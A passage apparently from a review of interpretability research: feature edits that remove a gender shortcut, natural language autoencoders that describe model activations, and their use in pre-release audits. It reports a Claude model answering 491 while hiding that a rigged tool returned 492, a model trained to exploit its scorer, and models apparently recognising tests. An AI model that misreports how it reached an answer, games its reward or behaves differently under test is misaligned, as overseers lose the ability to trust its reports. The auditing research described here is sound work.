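| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Match with gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
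|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Also retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We would expect a classifier that ignores gender to match it 50% of the time. The edited and retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors.

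For each feature, the judges looked at the passages from a general text collection where it was most active, and at the words it made more or less likely. They needed to understand these displays and to know that, for instance, female-associated language is not evidence of being a nurse. They did not need biographies that broke the usual link between gender and profession, which most correction methods require.

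But the judges were the researchers, who had built the training data so that gender was the shortcut. Marks and colleagues say the method can work when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. That is plausible, since a reader who sees dozens of features for women's names and pronouns would probably suspect that the model was using gender, but this experiment didn't test it. A shortcut based on a hospital's scanner settings would be much harder to recognise.

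### Wrong labels and simpler tools

A judgment about a feature is only as reliable as the feature's label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label for something that merely accompanies the real trigger can score well and then fail on different data, just as a classifier that learned a shortcut can.

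Ameisen and colleagues made such a mistake. From text examples, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5, and they realized their error only when they saw a plot of all 10,000 sums. No such complete list exists for refusals or professions. Interventions are the best reply to this objection, because a wrong label will often predict the wrong effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions reduce the problem, but the features a researcher manipulates still come from the replacement model.

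Another criticism is that simpler methods may do nearly as well. For the biographies, Marks and colleagues tried a method that classifies each text by its similarity to a set of named concepts. It reached 83.3% accuracy for profession and 67.7% for the worst group, well above the original classifier, without extra labels. Earlier research on ordinary neurons had found that language models add by combining rules of thumb. The new findings from the graphs were the features for pairs such as 6 and 9 and the connections between steps.

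Ordinary neurons worked badly for the biography classifier. Hardly any were readable, and even switching off 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data raised accuracy to only 75.5%. But this was one small model, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small set of neurons can be enough to describe a circuit. If that holds widely, there is one less reason to train a separate set of features.

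Lindsey and colleagues reply that simple tools often work well once someone has a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model represents the last digit of a sum can train a linear classifier to read it from the activations. Thinking of the hypothesis is harder, and they expect the difficulty to grow as models become more capable. This is a good argument for using graphs to explore a model, but it doesn't show that a graph gives a more accurate answer to a question someone has already asked.

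### Describing internal states in words

Graphs and features still need a trained reader. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation in ordinary language. They consist of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards a close match, which the researchers measure as:

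variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If the average error is 0.3 and guessing the mean would give an error of 1.0, the description has preserved 70% of the variation. The versions for three Claude models preserved 60% to 80%.

A description can score well without being true. The verbaliser could write "a recipe for soup" for every activation about contract law, and the reconstructor could learn to translate it back. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

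The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For instance, when the model read a text about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often right. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users still treat the overall score as the main test of a description.

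*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits a bell-shaped spread around 0 with the same average squared distance from 0. The best guess is 0 for both, with the same expected error, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The paper's alternative rewards a description for the whole range of activations it implies. In three model families, this limited the growth of false claims while keeping the descriptions useful.

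Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer people's questions about activations. The models matched or beat earlier methods at auditing tasks. The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the accuracy of their own versions by about 10 points.

### Changing a description and checking a model before release

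Researchers can also edit a description and use it to intervene on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the next line with the new rhyme about half the time, so the content of the description had some connection to what the model wrote.

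Anthropic has used these descriptions to check models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. The researchers could confirm this explanation from the data, without relying on the descriptions.

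In another check, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this by showing "ends in 91" features active while the model read the problem. As with 36 + 59, the reply gave a misleading impression of where the number came from.

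Claims about whether a model recognises a test are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers examined 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Under that rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per description would be enough to produce the 26%, if errors were independent. The low figure for real conversations makes false alarms a less likely explanation, unless test problems cause more of them.

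Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentages. Šekrst and Geld object that a feature for artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way, so the result doesn't prove that the model represented that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare tests. That is reasonable for a developer deciding which test to make more realistic, but a regulator might easily read 26% as measuring what the model believed.

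### Whether reading the text would do as well

A description is useful only if it tells us something we can't learn by reading the prompt and the output. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions add nothing for some tasks, because a model can answer from the original text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their basic tests too.

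In a harder test, they gave an AI agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. The training led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the agent had to find their common cause. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% without them. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

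Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things the model can't report. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged a writer's age group or native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the writing, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so a stronger model reading the text could have replaced the descriptions here. Developers can't always count on having a stronger model, especially when checking their newest one.

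The same researchers used a version of the hint test. They marked the right answers to 30 questions with a black square, put the square beside a wrong answer to the next question, and asked whether the description at that square showed if the hint had caused a mistake. To find out which mistakes the hint had caused, they removed it and ran the model again. Improved designs helped on most of their other tests but not on this one, and neither did training beyond an early stage. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study in which several methods based on activations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.
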